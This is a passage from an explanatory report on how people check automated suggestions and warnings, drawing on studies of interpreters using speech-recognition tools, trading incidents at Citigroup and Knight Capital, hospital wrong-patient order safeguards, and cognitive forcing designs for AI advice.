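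However, the researchers had replaced every spoken number with a beep, so the students had nothing to check the screen against. The display was also always right. The experiment therefore shows how long interpreters can wait for a number they only have to relay. Someone who has to compare the number with what they heard may need it sooner, before the memory fades. The delays also came in the same order for everyone, so practice may have improved performance at the middle delays and tiredness may have worsened it at the longest.

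Interpreting students make far fewer mistakes with numbers when a tool displays them. Pisani and Fantinuoli found that students' error rate fell from 39.8% to 14.8% with a working tool. Russello and Carbutto report that the rate fell from 32.3% to 9.8% in a study by Defrancq and Fantinuoli, whose tool displayed numbers with 96% precision. But Du and Muñoz Martín point out that only two of the six participants in that study benefited significantly.

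Desmet and colleagues used slides to imitate a perfect tool that showed every number correctly and without delay, but their students still got 13.5% of the numbers wrong. Relaying every number as shown would have produced no errors, so the students weren't simply reading out the screen. Some may not have looked at the screen in time, or may have stumbled while reading a long number aloud.

Before these tools existed, interpreters already got suggestions from the colleague in the booth, who often writes down numbers for them. In Russello and Carbutto's experiment in Rome, students with InterpretBank rendered numbers about as accurately as students with a human boothmate, despite the software's delays. This was a small pilot study, so it can't rule out a moderate difference either way. Still, a human boothmate is a fairer standard than perfection, since a colleague can also mishear a number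 or write it down too late.

### When the screen is wrong

Gains in accuracy don't show whether interpreters check the display. To find out, researchers have to count how often interpreters repeat the numbers it gets wrong. There is little direct evidence of this kind. The student in Rome who said "174 million" is one possible case, and Defrancq and Fantinuoli reported some evidence of overreliance.

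One reason for the shortage is that a good tool makes few mistakes. At 96% precision, researchers would need about 2,500 displayed numbers to observe 100 wrong ones. That is about 39 interpretations of a speech with as many numbers as the one in Rome, so planting errors is much quicker.

In *Multimodal processing in simultaneous interpreting with text*, by Chmiel, Janikowski and Lijewska, 24 professional conference interpreters interpreted a speech while seeing a written text of it that differed from the spoken words in some numbers, names and ordinary words. Interpreters often work with a speaker's script, and the professional rule is to follow the speaker when the two differ, since speakers sometimes depart from their scripts.

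The interpreters tended to follow the text instead. Seeing the text made them less accurate where it differed from the speech, and the researchers found no evidence that it helped where the two matched. The interpreters were more accurate on numbers than on the other two kinds of item, so the result doesn't mean that they usually get a number wrong when the text is wrong.

Chmiel and colleagues offer two explanations. People may prioritize what they see over what they hear, a tendency known as the Colavita effect, or the interpreters may have chosen the text because it seemed less risky. The second explanation resembles the argument that following the machine is safer for the reviewer.

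This is the best evidence that experienced people repeat errors they could have caught by listening. But the errors were in a speaker's script, which interpreters may trust more than a speech recogniser's output. Interpreters can also read a script ahead of the speaker, so they may settle on a wrong word before hearing the right one. A recogniser's output always comes after the speech, which gives interpreters a chance to form their own idea first. Having that chance seemed to reduce overreliance among hurried people in the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues.

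### Hard-to-hear speakers

An unfamiliar accent should make it harder for interpreters to check a live transcript. Yu and Shao tested this in *Does automatic speech recognition help in consecutive interpreting that involves varying accents?* with 24 Chinese student interpreters who had practised with live transcripts in five two-hour sessions. Each student interpreted four short English speeches, two by an American and two by a Brazilian with a Portuguese accent, and had a transcript for one speech by each speaker.

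The students were interpreting consecutively, meaning they listened to the whole speech and took notes before giving their version. They had more time than a simultaneous interpreter, and the full transcript was still on the screen when they began to speak.

With the transcript, the students interpreted more completely and accurately, but they spoke more slowly and paused more often. Overall quality didn't change significantly. For the accented speeches only, the transcript also made their Chinese less natural and less grammatical. Yu and Shao suggest that the students relied too heavily on the transcript when the speaker was hard to follow, and translated it too literally. Some students stopped taking notes.

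This is evidence that the students relied more heavily on the transcripts, but not that they repeated errors from them. The researchers inferred overreliance from the quality of the Chinese and from how the students behaved, and didn't count repeated transcription mistakes. The transcripts were mostly right. Relying on them made the students' style somewhat worse, but the students conveyed the content more accurately with either accent.

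Accents may still be a problem, because the same speaker can be hard for both the interpreter and the software to understand. The recogniser got 3.0% and 5.8% of words wrong in the two accented speeches, compared with 1.6% and 2.1% in the American ones. Two speakers are too few to generalise from, and many of the errors in the worst transcript were in small words that hardly affected the meaning. But if interpreters and software often struggle with the same speakers, interpreters will tend to see the most errors when they are least able to catch them.

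A transcript can apparently help interpreters even when it contains many errors. In *Integrating automatic speech recognition into remote healthcare interpreting*, Tan, Orăsan and Braun (2025) had four recent graduates interpret recorded consultations between a kidney specialist and a patient. The speech recognition software got 15 to 20% of the doctor's words wrong, yet the graduates interpreted better with the full transcript, or with a ChatGPT summary of it, than with neither. They probably corrected or ignored many of the errors, because they would hardly have improved if they had repeated them all. But the recording paused after each turn until the interpreter was ready to continue, which removed most of the time pressure. The study had only four participants, and Tan and colleagues treat the results as a test of their method.

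Interpreters may also respond to errors by ignoring the tool, as one did at the patent hearing. An interpreter who does this also loses the numbers that the tool gets right, and a researcher who counts only the errors that interpreters repeat would miss that loss. Frittella and colleagues concluded from the hearing that developers need to adapt the speech recogniser to highly technical content and that interpreters need training in how to use the tool.

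### Two hundred numbers

An interpreter can do worse by checking the tool's suggestions than by relaying them. As a made-up example, suppose a speech contains 200 numbers and the tool displays all of them with 96% precision, so 192 are right and 8 are wrong. An interpreter who relays the display says 192 numbers correctly and repeats the 8 errors.

A second interpreter checks the display and hears two-thirds of the numbers clearly. When a number they heard clearly differs from the one on the display, they say the one they heard. Otherwise they say the displayed number. If they never mishear a number they think they heard clearly, they catch about 5 of the 8 errors and introduce no new ones.

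A third interpreter catches just as many errors but sometimes confidently mishears a number, and so rejects 5% of the correct numbers, or about 10 of the 192.

| Interpreter | Display errors repeated | Right numbers spoiled | Numbers said correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays everything | 8 | 0 | 192 |
| Checks and never mishears | about 3 | 0 | about 197 |
| Checks but sometimes mishears | about 3 | about 10 | about 187 |

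The third interpreter has a d′ of about 2, better than reviewer A's, but still gets fewer numbers right than the interpreter who relays everything. To do better than relaying everything, the third interpreter would have to turn fewer than about 5 correct numbers, or less than 3%, into errors.

Going by their error rates, Defrancq and Fantinuoli's participants would have said about 135 of 200 numbers correctly without the tool and about 180 with it. Reading out every number on the screen would have given them 192. Even if they had repeated all 8 of the tool's errors, at least 12 of their 20 mistakes would have been on numbers that it displayed correctly. These first-time users therefore made more mistakes by failing to use correct numbers on the screen than by repeating wrong ones.

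The count treats all mistakes as equally bad, though. If a doctor says "15 milligrams" and the screen shows "50", an interpreter who relays "50" could do more harm than one who leaves out several dates. The patient may hear only the interpreter and have no reason to suspect a mistake. It makes sense for interpreters to use the display by default but trust their ears when they clearly heard something different and the number matters. Nobody has shown how reliably they can make that choice in a second or two.

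## Trading desks

On a trading desk, the trader usually decides what to buy or sell, and the software warns if the order looks wrong. Interpreters, by contrast, check numbers that software proposes.

Most of the public evidence on how traders handle these warnings comes from investigations of trades that went wrong. The most detailed investigations concern Citigroup's London business, which two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined in 2024. Their findings are in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

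### How an order reaches the exchange

At Citigroup, a large share order passed through four stages:

1. The trader entered it in an order system called PTE, either as a single stock or as a *basket* of many stocks.
2. PTE compared the order with preset limits. If it exceeded a soft limit, the trader saw a warning and could override it. If it exceeded a hard limit, PTE blocked it.
3. PTE passed the rest to CitiSmart, whose algorithms cut each order into small pieces and could spread them over hours, so that a big sale didn't push the price down all at once.
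4. A router sent the pieces to the exchanges.

The trader could correct or cancel an order before it left PTE. After that, the trader and the monitoring staff could only watch the order and cancel whatever hadn't yet traded. A completed sale generally stands, so the bank has to buy the shares back at the going price.

Order routers send small orders too fast for anyone to approve each one. In May 2021, a software fault made Citigroup's router send about 600 orders a second for a single stock, more than a million in half an hour. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority found that the same fault had switched off the control that would have alerted the bank's monitoring staff, and it was the exchange that noticed the problem.

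### Fourteen minutes at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a client asked Citigroup to sell a large number of contracts tied to a world share index. The deal left the bank exposed to a fall in share prices. To offset part of that risk, a trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares.

At 08:54, the trader entered the basket directly into PTE, because a spreadsheet tool for building baskets wasn't working. PTE had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket came to about $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

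The trader checked the size, but looked at a field that was wrong that morning. The field normally multiplied the number of units by the index price. A price feed was down, so PTE used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Sixty-five came from hard limits and the rest from soft ones. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without scrolling. The hard limits removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", which showed that 291 orders remained, worth about $196 billion in total.

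CitiSmart began processing the orders at 08:56:40. Within six seconds, 284 alerts had appeared on a monitoring screen, one for each incoming order above $25 million. The team that usually watched this screen was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't raise the alarm. As European share prices fell, that desk called other trading desks and looked through the news to find out why. A separate risk team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The risk team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

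At 09:07, the trader opened a different system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's deal. It should have shown a long position of about $1.1 billion, which would gain if share prices rose. Instead it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A European share index had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The bank lost $48 million on the trade, and the two regulators fined it about £61.6 million in total.

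The case shows how a trader responded to correct warnings about their own mistake, much like a doctor closing a valid drug alert. It is weak evidence on whether people catch an AI's errors. But the machine also made one error, the figure of −58,000,000, and the trader accepted it even though the right figure was on the same screen.

### Reading 711 warnings

Reading 711 warnings at two seconds each would take about 24 minutes, which is longer than the whole incident. Reading only the 18 visible lines would take 36 seconds. The first pop-up appeared at 08:56 and orders reached CitiSmart at 08:56:40, so the trader dealt with both pop-ups in at most 40 seconds.

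But the trader didn't need to read the whole list, because one warning that a stock had exceeded the size limit was enough to show that something was badly wrong. The soft limit for a single stock was $50 million, so one stock would have had to make up 86% of the $58 million basket to reach it. A correctly entered basket should therefore have produced no warnings about size.

The trader's response to the second pop-up is even harder to explain by a lack of time. The pop-up contained little more than two numbers, and the $196 billion was about 3,400 times what the trader meant to sell. The trader chose to move fast, even though the algorithm was going to spread the sales over the rest of the day and pausing for half a minute would have made little difference.

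A more likely explanation is that the trader had learned to expect pop-ups that didn't matter. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk had closed a pop-up warning that some orders would carry price limits. The warning was correct, because a software update had mistakenly applied clients' price limits to the bank's own trades. The orders went through slowly until that trader noticed, and the loss was small. That trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits.

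*The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the pop-up's design may have trained traders to click through warnings, since one click dismissed them all. Hospitals that overload doctors with warnings have a similar problem. Market data were also missing on the morning of 2 May 2022, so the trader may have mistaken the pop-up for another data problem, though this is a guess.

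The most useful warning was at the bottom of the 711-line list. PTE had a soft limit of $100 million for a whole basket, and the warning for that limit should have stated the basket's total value. But someone who scrolled down to it would have learned only that the total "cannot be found" because of missing market data.

### What the limits stopped

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
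| Blocked by PTE's hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by CitiSmart before trading | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by CitiSmart during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value. A small part of that was luck, because CitiSmart rejected the seven orders because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday, not because of their size.

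The trader approved the order twice within 40 seconds. About ten minutes later, while supervising, they noticed the mistake because a figure in a separate system didn't match what they expected, and they cancelled the order. No person had intervened before then. This fits the argument that people can catch mistakes while supervising that they miss when approving, but the discovery was partly luck, because the trader had opened that system to check something else.

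The staff whose job was to supervise did worse. The bank sold about $100 million of shares a minute on average. If one of them had phoned the trader at 09:00, and cancelling had taken as long as it eventually did, the bank would have sold roughly half as much.

Better limits would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit on the total value of a basket, in place since 2013 and set at $4 billion in 2022, but the London desk had no such limit. London's hard limit for a single stock was $2 billion, about 12,000 times the average order in the basket the trader meant to send. CitiSmart also suspended trading in a stock once its price moved by 15%. The bank had raised that threshold from 5% at the start of the COVID pandemic and hadn't reviewed it since.

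Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup applied the $4 billion basket limit to London, cut the limit for a single stock to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%. These changes would have blocked the $444 billion basket, but smaller mistakes could still get through. A basket ten times too large, worth $580 million, would have been well below the new basket limit. If the soft limits stayed the same, it would probably have triggered only one size warning, from the $100 million limit, and the trader could have overridden it.

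The bank can't solve this by setting the hard limit just above $58 million, because the desk also handles much bigger genuine trades. The client's deal that morning had created an exposure of more than $1 billion. Stopping a moderate-sized error therefore still depends on the trader paying attention to a warning.

### An auction about to close

Few documented cases involve a trading warning with a real deadline. The PRA describes one from May 2018. A client was moving shares to Citigroup from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell about 3.5 million shares of one company at the day's closing price. The two orders would have cancelled out, but the exchange rejected both because each exceeded its €20 million limit for a single order.

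Monitoring staff saw that the exchange had rejected the purchase. They split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, before the closing auction ended. They didn't see the alert about the rejected sale until the auction was over. The purchase pushed up the price with no sale to balance it, and the bank lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

The deadline mattered because a few more minutes would have let the staff find the second alert. But they also didn't know that the two orders belonged together. The trader hadn't told them, and their screen neither linked related orders nor put the largest first. Reading the alert they did see more carefully would not have revealed the connection.

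### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the effects of a software error on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares.

Over the preceding days, Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers in its order router, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server, they started the old function, which no longer counted how many shares it had traded. It therefore kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

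From about 8:01, well before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent 97 automated emails to a group of staff, mentioning the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, and a shortage of time can't be the reason, because staff had nearly an hour and a half. But Knight hadn't designed the emails as warnings, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, so they are better evidence of a badly designed alarm than of how people respond to one they recognise.

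After the market opened, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute. It also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first action under a 2010 rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013).

Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened. Their monitoring program relied entirely on people to spot problems. It gave no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders.

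Technical staff then tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old function on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Knight's staff saw the symptoms early but tried to repair the system instead of shutting it off. In the earlier example, a supervisor took five minutes to notice a problem and stop the machine, but stopping it can take longer than that example assumed. Supervisors need a rule for when to shut a system off, since they may otherwise keep looking for the cause while the losses grow.

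### Rules for limits, alerts and stop buttons

European rules for firms that trade by algorithm rely little on a trader's quick judgement. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires automatic limits on the price, value and number of shares in an order, and on how many messages a firm sends to an exchange. If a trading strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must switch off until a designated person turns it back on.

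A firm may still send an order that its own limits have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the request and a designated person has to authorise it, which is a slower and more independent check than clicking a button marked "Override soft warnings".

The European Commission also requires a "kill functionality", which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The UK has its own version of the rules, the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

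While an algorithm is trading, both the trader in charge and independent risk staff must monitor it. The software must produce alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. The people monitoring it must respond "in a timely manner", with no specific time limit. At Citigroup, the 284 alerts appeared within six seconds, but nobody cancelled the order for nearly 14 minutes.

The rules also let firms choose the size of most limits, although regulators can punish a bad choice, as they did at Citigroup. Firms must control who can change a limit. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's traders made about 985 changes, 31 of them increases, to a maximum trade size in a system that quotes prices to clients. They made these changes without the approval that bank policy required, and the PRA found that they didn't know they needed it.

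More recent evidence on limits is somewhat reassuring. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade by algorithm and found that all of them had adequate automatic checks before orders went out. But some firms hadn't made clear who was responsible for the controls, some tested their algorithms in too narrow a range of market conditions, and some compliance staff understood the controls poorly. The FCA required two of the firms to formally attest that they would make improvements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

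The review started from the firms' own assessments, which the regulator followed up with data requests and meetings. It covered specialist trading firms, not banks like Citigroup, and didn't measure how often traders respond correctly to a warning. In a call for views that closed in February 2026, the FCA said it was also working on AI in wholesale markets, partly by testing systems in live use. The statement set no new standard for human review.

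### Whether traders' overrides help

There is very little direct evidence on whether professional traders improve results when they override an algorithm's prices or recommendations. *Humans in charge of trading robots*, by Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, reports that researchers controlled the trading programs in nearly all earlier experiments, so the participants had nothing to override.

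Asparouhova and colleagues had Australian university students trade a made-up security over 15 rounds. The students knew what it was worth in each round. In four sessions they could only trade by hand. In the other 13 they could also launch simple programs, or robots, to trade for them. Some could stop a robot whenever they liked, while others had to let it run.

The robots didn't bring prices closer to the security's true value, and being able to stop them made no significant difference. Prices were off by an average of 179 cents when students traded only by hand and 172 cents when they could stop their robots. When they couldn't stop them, prices were off by 209 cents, or 161 if students also faced a penalty for not using a robot. With only three to seven sessions for each version, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

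The students who could stop their robots launched about 11 per round and halted about 9. In the first round of one session they launched 35, though only five were running at any one time. Asparouhova and colleagues blame this constant switching for large price swings, which suggests that frequent intervention can do harm.

Other results favour human involvement. Students who traded by hand alongside their robots earned more than the others, though they may simply have been better traders. The odds that a trade was part of a sudden price drop were about 65% lower if it involved a manual order, but some small manual orders made sudden price rises more likely. Nobody had to judge whether a machine's recommendation was right, though, because each robot followed its owner's instructions.

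The remaining evidence comes from incidents, which over-represent failures. Suppose traders at a bank make 100 serious typing errors in ten years and cancel 99 of them after a warning. Regulators would probably investigate only the one that got through, and anyone who relied on their reports would conclude that traders ignore warnings. The Citigroup trader missed a total thousands of times too large, which is striking because traders should be able to learn what a normal order looks like. But a single case can't show how often traders miss such errors.

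A bank could find out by reviewing samples of the warnings its traders overrode and the warnings they heeded, as hospitals could with drug alerts. But in August 2020, nearly two years before the $444 billion basket, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft limits in PTE were appropriate.

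## Pauses, re-entry and hard stops

The Citigroup trader cleared hundreds of correct warnings with one click on a soft block. Designers who want to prevent this can make users wait before they click, require them to enter information first, or block the action altogether. The best trials of these methods come from hospitals, and several deal with orders that doctors enter for the wrong patient.

*A National Web Conference on Assessing Safety Risks Associated With EHRs* (Classen and Adelman, 2016) describes one such order. A first-year resident ordered 70 mg of methadone, a strong opioid, for an 87-year-old woman instead of the intended patient, who was on the same list. A pharmacist approved the order and a trainee nurse gave her the drug. Staff later found her without a pulse, and she was put on a breathing tube in intensive care.

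### One click or three facts

Few wrong-patient orders get reported, so Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, first estimated how common they were by searching for orders that a clinician cancelled within 10 minutes and then placed for a different patient within the next 10. Phone calls to clinicians confirmed that 170 of 223 such events were wrong-patient orders. The researchers estimated that four hospitals had 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009, or 58 per 100,000 orders.

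They then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one group ordered as usual. Another saw the patient's name, sex and age on opening the order screen and had to click once to confirm them. The third had to type in the patient's initials, sex and age before they could open the order screen.

The click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient event by 16% and retyping reduced them by 41%. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the plausible range is 2 to 28% for the click and 29 to 50% for retyping. According to Adelman's slides for the web conference, the click took 0.5 seconds and retyping took 6.6 seconds.

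Retyping therefore took about five times as much of the clinicians' time per error averted as the click. For the additional errors that only retyping averted, it took about eight times as much time per error as the click. A hospital that wanted only to minimize the time spent per error averted would choose the click, but most of its errors would remain.

The causes of the errors suggest why retyping prevents more of them. Interruptions or distractions led to 137 of the 170 confirmed errors. Green and Adelman (2016), in *New Patient Mistakenly Checked in as Another*, explain that clinicians who switch between patients may forget, after an interruption, that they had switched. They then have the wrong record open even though they know which patient they want.

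A clinician in this position can click "confirm" without comparing anything. Half a second is enough to read two words at an ordinary speed, so many of these clinicians probably didn't take in the name, sex and age. To retype these details, a clinician has to retrieve them. If they do so from memory, they type the details of the patient they have in mind, and the computer detects that these don't match the open record.

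Re-entry fails if clinicians copy the patient's details from the open record, because the details will match even if the record belongs to the wrong patient. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a similar system at a hospital in the Bronx, which required clinicians to enter the patient's initials and year of birth. It allowed one mismatch, in case of a typing error, and blocked the order after a second. But the window covered only about three-quarters of the screen, so clinicians could copy the details from the top of the record behind it.

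Errors in that emergency department fell by 35%, from about six a week to four. The comparison covered only eight weeks after the change, and numbers this small could fall that much by chance. Retyping added 6.2 seconds to each ordering session at first, but only 4.0 for clinicians who knew the system. They may have become better at typing the details or at copying them.

### What a 2.5-second delay costs

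*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (2015) reports on a simpler design in five New York emergency departments. A window appeared at the start of each ordering session, and clinicians had to wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

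The researchers didn't randomise anyone, but the reduction remained when they used hospital inpatients as a comparison group. Two years later the error rate was still 24.8% below its starting level, so most of the benefit lasted after clinicians got used to the window. Clinicians looked at the window for 4.2 seconds on average, much longer than the compulsory wait.

Each error averted cost 1.5 hours of physicians' time. The cost per order follows from the error rates:

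- errors averted per 1,000 orders: 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6
- orders per error averted: 1,000 ÷ 0.6 = about 1,667
- time per order: 5,400 seconds ÷ 1,667 = about 3.2 seconds

This is less than the 4.2 seconds per window because one session can include several orders. The window added an average of 2.1 minutes per shift, so a physician would prevent one error about every 43 shifts.

The same sum works for any pause:

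time per error averted = time per order ÷ (error rate × share of errors averted)

The time spent per averted error therefore depends heavily on how common errors are. Green and Adelman give a much lower rate for emergency departments, 43 wrong-patient orders per 100,000. If the same delay averted 30% of those, averting each one would take about 7 hours in total.

Whether averting an error is worth even 1.5 hours of physicians' time depends on how much harm the error would have done. Adelman's slides classify 166 of the errors from 2009 as potentially life-threatening and another 359 as potentially serious, together about a tenth of the estimated total. If the delay in New York averted the same mix, it would take about 15 hours of physicians' time to avert each potentially serious or life-threatening order, and nearly 50 hours to avert each potentially life-threatening one.

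That would be a good use of time if each of those orders would otherwise have reached a patient. But clinicians had cancelled the orders in the 2009 data themselves, after 78 seconds on average, so many would have done no harm. However, The Hospitalist points out that the method counts only mistakes that somebody noticed and corrected, so it would miss an order like the one for methadone, which reached the patient. The delay is far more useful if it also prevents such errors, but the study can't show whether it does.

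Clinicians in the New York study backed out of about one ordering session in 200 because they had the wrong patient. Each window took 4.2 seconds, so the 1.5 hours spent per error averted in the official count covers nearly 1,300 windows and about six sessions abandoned for this reason. Clinicians might have noticed most of the other five mistakes before placing an order. But some might have become wrong orders that nobody noticed, in which case the true time spent per error averted is less than 1.5 hours.

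A department could also limit the pause to the orders that matter most. Medicines made up just 21% of the retracted orders, diagnostic procedures 41%, and nursing and miscellaneous orders 38%. Someone would first have to establish which types of order do the most harm when they go to the wrong patient.

### Whether the seconds do the work

| Design | Time taken | Fall in wrong-patient events | Comparison |
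|---|---|---|---|
| One click | 0.5 seconds | 16% | randomised |
| 2.5-second delay | 4.2 seconds on average | 30% | before and after |
| Retyping initials and birth year | 4.0 to 6.2 seconds | 35% | before and after, one department |
| Retyping initials, sex and age | 6.6 seconds | 41% | randomised |

The longer a design delayed people, the more errors it prevented. Retyping may therefore work only because it takes longer, and a seven-second wait might prevent as many errors. No trial has compared retyping with a wait of the same length.

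Studies of patient photographs offer some evidence that the information matters more than the wait. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covered more than 2.5 million orders and found fewer wrong-patient errors when the record displayed the patient's face. Displaying the photograph took none of the clinician's time. At a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of an error when there was a photograph, about the same reduction as with retyping.

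Neither study assigned photographs at random. Patients with photographs may differ from those without, for instance because staff had more time to register them. Rzewnicki and colleagues did adjust for differences between patients, clinicians and orders. Still, if a photograph can work as well as 6.6 seconds of typing, a hospital should try the photograph first.

More distinctive names can help too. A neonatal unit stopped calling newborns "Babygirl Jackson" and began using the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson". According to Columbia University, this reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 36%.

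### A stop that prescribers could hardly pass

The designs so far let clinicians carry on once they have confirmed the right patient. A hard stop prevents the action even if the clinician is sure about it.

Between August 2006 and February 2007, researchers at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia tested an alert that was close to a hard stop. It appeared when a clinician ordered warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the alert or to the hospitals' standard practice. The desired response was to go 10 minutes after the alert without reordering the drug that triggered it.

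Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 near hard stops (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 cases in the other group (13.5%). Few changes to a warning have had such a large effect. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed urgent treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin.

If clinicians in the hard-stop group had responded like the others, they would have given the desired response about 26 times instead of 111. So the stop changed about 85 decisions and delayed four treatments, or roughly one delay for every 21 changed decisions. The stop would be worthwhile if those 21 changes prevented more harm than the one delay caused. The trial can't show whether they did, because it measured orders rather than bleeding.

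The results don't show that clinicians checked the alerts better. The researchers counted every dropped order as a success, but dropping the order was the wrong outcome for at least four patients. A hard stop makes people comply more often whether the warning is right or wrong, so it can leave their ability to tell the two apart (d′) unchanged. A hospital that uses a hard stop needs the rule behind it to be nearly always right, or a fast way to override it for the exceptions.

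Requiring prescribers to answer an alert without blocking the order may achieve nothing. In another randomised trial, some prescribers who combined warfarin with an anti-inflammatory drug got a customised alert that they had to answer, while others got the ordinary commercial alert. Prescribers gave the desired response to 25% of the customised alerts and 28% of the ordinary ones.

Retyping a patient's initials is also just a required response, yet it worked, perhaps because the computer can check whether the initials are right. If an alert accepts any answer, a prescriber who has already decided can enter one and move on. The two warfarin trials also involved different drug combinations, and prescribers may have had better reasons for one combination than the other, so the comparison is only suggestive.

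### Making people think about an AI's suggestion

PSNet's *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (2014), a summary from a US government patient-safety site, calls retyping a "forcing function". Researchers who study AI advice use a similar term, *cognitive forcing function*, for a design that interrupts quick, habitual decisions and pushes people to reason.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from about ten options, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and explained its suggestions. It identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

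Some participants saw the suggestion straight away, with or without a note about the AI's confidence. Others, in the forcing designs, had to click to see it, answer first and then revise, or wait 30 seconds while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. Another group had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
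| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Forcing made no difference to overall accuracy. The published averages imply that it made people less likely to follow the AI when it was right. They chose the ingredient it suggested about 67% of the time with forcing, compared with about 72% when they saw the suggestion at once.

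These figures put d′ at about 0.2 without forcing and 0.5 with it. People got better at separating good suggestions from bad ones, but only to about the level Berger and colleagues found for advice in general. Some of the gain may have come from people who worked out the answer themselves and paid little attention to the suggestion instead of checking it. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a button.

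People found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less on average, but those differences weren't statistically significant. The clearer pattern was that people who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that picks the design its users prefer may therefore pick the one that lets more errors through.

Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of participants who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy mental effort. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved at spotting the ingredient.

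Later studies give mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, on finding the shortest route through a network and correcting short texts. Giving people only part of the AI's explanation, so that they had to work out the rest, reduced overreliance on its wrong answers. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), in a review of earlier work, describes a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence, especially among people who don't enjoy mental effort.

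What people are asked to think about also seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing and the AI's draft. Before accepting or rejecting the draft, some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both.

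Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work feel harder. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so here too their opinions didn't match what worked best. They took longer than seconds, because they had a plan and a draft to read.

### When the mistake is the AI's

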